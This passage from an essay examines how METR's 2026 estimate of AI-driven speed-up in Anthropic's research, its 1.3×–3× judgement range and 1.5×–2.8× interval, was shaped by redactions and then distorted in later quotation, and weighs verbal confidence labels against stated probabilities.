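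The speed-up is the recent growth rate divided by the earlier one, so it depends as much on the earlier trend as on the recent one. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, a recent rate of 29 points a year is a speed-up of only 1.45×. The 95% interval accounts for chance variation in the earlier slope, but not for the possibility that 2023 to 2025 is a poor baseline.

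The judgement range takes into account doubts of this kind and evidence unrelated to the index. It also concerns capabilities on well-specified tasks in general, rather than the AECI scores that the interval covers. METR was even less certain about broader, less well-specified work. AECI favors tasks whose answers a program can check, so it could overstate the speed-up, but METR also saw signs that it had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

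METR did not say how likely the true value is to fall within its judgement range. Read literally, 1.3× and 3× are examples of values that would not surprise it rather than limits. The missing probability matters most to readers concerned about extreme values. If METR's beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a speed-up above 4× is about 13% if the range covers the middle 50% of that curve, 1.5% if it covers the middle 80%, and less than 0.1% if it covers the middle 95%. "Would not be surprised" is compatible with the first two readings and perhaps the third.

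METR attributes its central estimate, the twofold figure, to most of the staff who worked on the project, and reports considerable uncertainty and disagreement within the team. A range agreed on by a divided team may be narrower than the full spread of its members' views, as with Kumar and Manning's average of two conflicting growth rates.

METR described other conclusions in words, without giving ranges. It was "confident" that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that perhaps 80% of the current speed-up came from AI. It saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident because its view had changed several times during the study. METR's wording makes clear that the three statements deserve very different amounts of trust.

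### What the redactions leave for readers to check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that the redactions mattered, and include a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

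The redactions make some ranges harder to check than others. Readers can see the AECI scores on METR's chart and judge whether the trend bends. They can also compare the result with Anthropic's figure of 1.7×, from the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. But readers cannot check how METR got from 1.5×–2.8× to 1.3×–3×, or why it chose 2× instead of 1.4×, because much of the evidence for those steps is missing.

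Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold them, but readers still have to treat the judgement range as expert testimony. METR wrote that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

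Readers can weigh METR's testimony by looking at its relationship with Anthropic. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. However, METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

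The blogger Zvi infers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR was allowed to publish only part of its case and that the full case is stronger. METR's own description supports this less than it seems to, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Full publication might well have widened some readers' ranges.

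Replacing a number with a word can deprive readers of information, as an earlier Anthropic document shows. The public version, from August 2026, described AI's boost to Anthropic's research as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but it would have been equally accurate for an estimate of 1.2.

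The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speed-up due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A range of 1.3× to 3× centered on 2× does not show whether the pace of progress has doubled. But Anthropic's threshold also applies if the company expects such a speed-up, so the policy can take effect before the measurements are conclusive.

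### How the ranges changed in quotation

Within days, other writers were treating the two values METR had described as unsurprising as limits. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the real figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Zvi called the range a "CI" in his summary, though he quoted METR's full sentence further down. Globaia also quoted METR's wording, but elsewhere shortened it to "anywhere from 1.3× to 3×" and changed METR's "confident" to "ruled out".

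NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR believed the rate of improvement "had doubled", although it mentioned the team's disagreements in the same sentence. Infobae, Zvi and Globaia reported the calculated interval more completely, giving both its range, 1.5 to 2.8, and its 95% level.

Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* praised the warnings in METR's first technical report on time horizons but complained that METR's blog and tweets left them out, and that other people on Twitter then amplified the claims.

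Dropping a range does most damage when someone builds further estimates on the central figure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Training compute also drives progress and has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
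2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labor and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must have become more productive by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Further improvements get harder to find as research speeds up, so the factor today may be around 10.

The second step magnifies any error in the starting figure. Under the same assumptions, a 1.3× speed-up would require labor to be only 2 to 3 times as productive, while a 3× speed-up would require it to be 16 to 25 times as productive. The top of METR's range is a little over twice the bottom, but after the second step the gap is roughly tenfold. Cotra calls the final figure very uncertain.

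Cotra also notes that it agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimated that AI made them about 12 times as fast. According to Infobae, METR had labeled those answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Readers who don't see that label could take the agreement as much stronger support than it is.

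The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used the range more carefully. Globaia describes how the group ran its model at several speeds, including values near both ends of METR's range. From the central estimate and METR's guess of 80%, the group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7×. Its work also raises the question of whether the speed-up will last, which none of METR's three ranges covers. If it was a one-time jump, 2027 brings about two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the group's model gives four to five years.

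### For and against labels

Labels are useful mainly for doubts that nobody knows how to quantify. Choosing "Likely" takes a minute, whereas a defensible probability that all the compute estimates share a bias could take weeks to produce and would still depend on judgement. A label can also be more honest than widening an interval by an arbitrary amount, which would present a guess as a calculation. As the algorithmic progress figure shows, a weak label can alert readers to a problem that the interval doesn't reflect.

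Nobody can score an undefined label such as "Confident" the way one can score a 90% prediction interval, so critics can object that the label cannot be wrong. A looser check is still possible. Over many revisions, figures labeled "Confident" should move outside their published intervals less often than figures labeled "Likely". If they do not, the labels add nothing. This check would require an archive of old figures, intervals and labels, which a dashboard that replaces its contents does not provide by itself.

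Labels also give too little information about the source of uncertainty. "Likely" could reflect poor data, a contested definition or doubts about whether the trend will continue, and a reader would respond differently to each. METR's "very weak evidence" worked better because METR gave selection effects as the reason. Epoch AI's remark that chip performance had improved in spurts also worked better.

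A judgement range avoids some of these faults because it shows how far off the authors think they might be, and in which direction. METR's range would have been more useful with a probability attached, such as "We put 80% on 1.3× to 3×", using whatever percentage matched METR's beliefs. That wording is as short as the original, and other writers would have been more likely to copy it correctly, judging by how accurately they copied the 95% interval.
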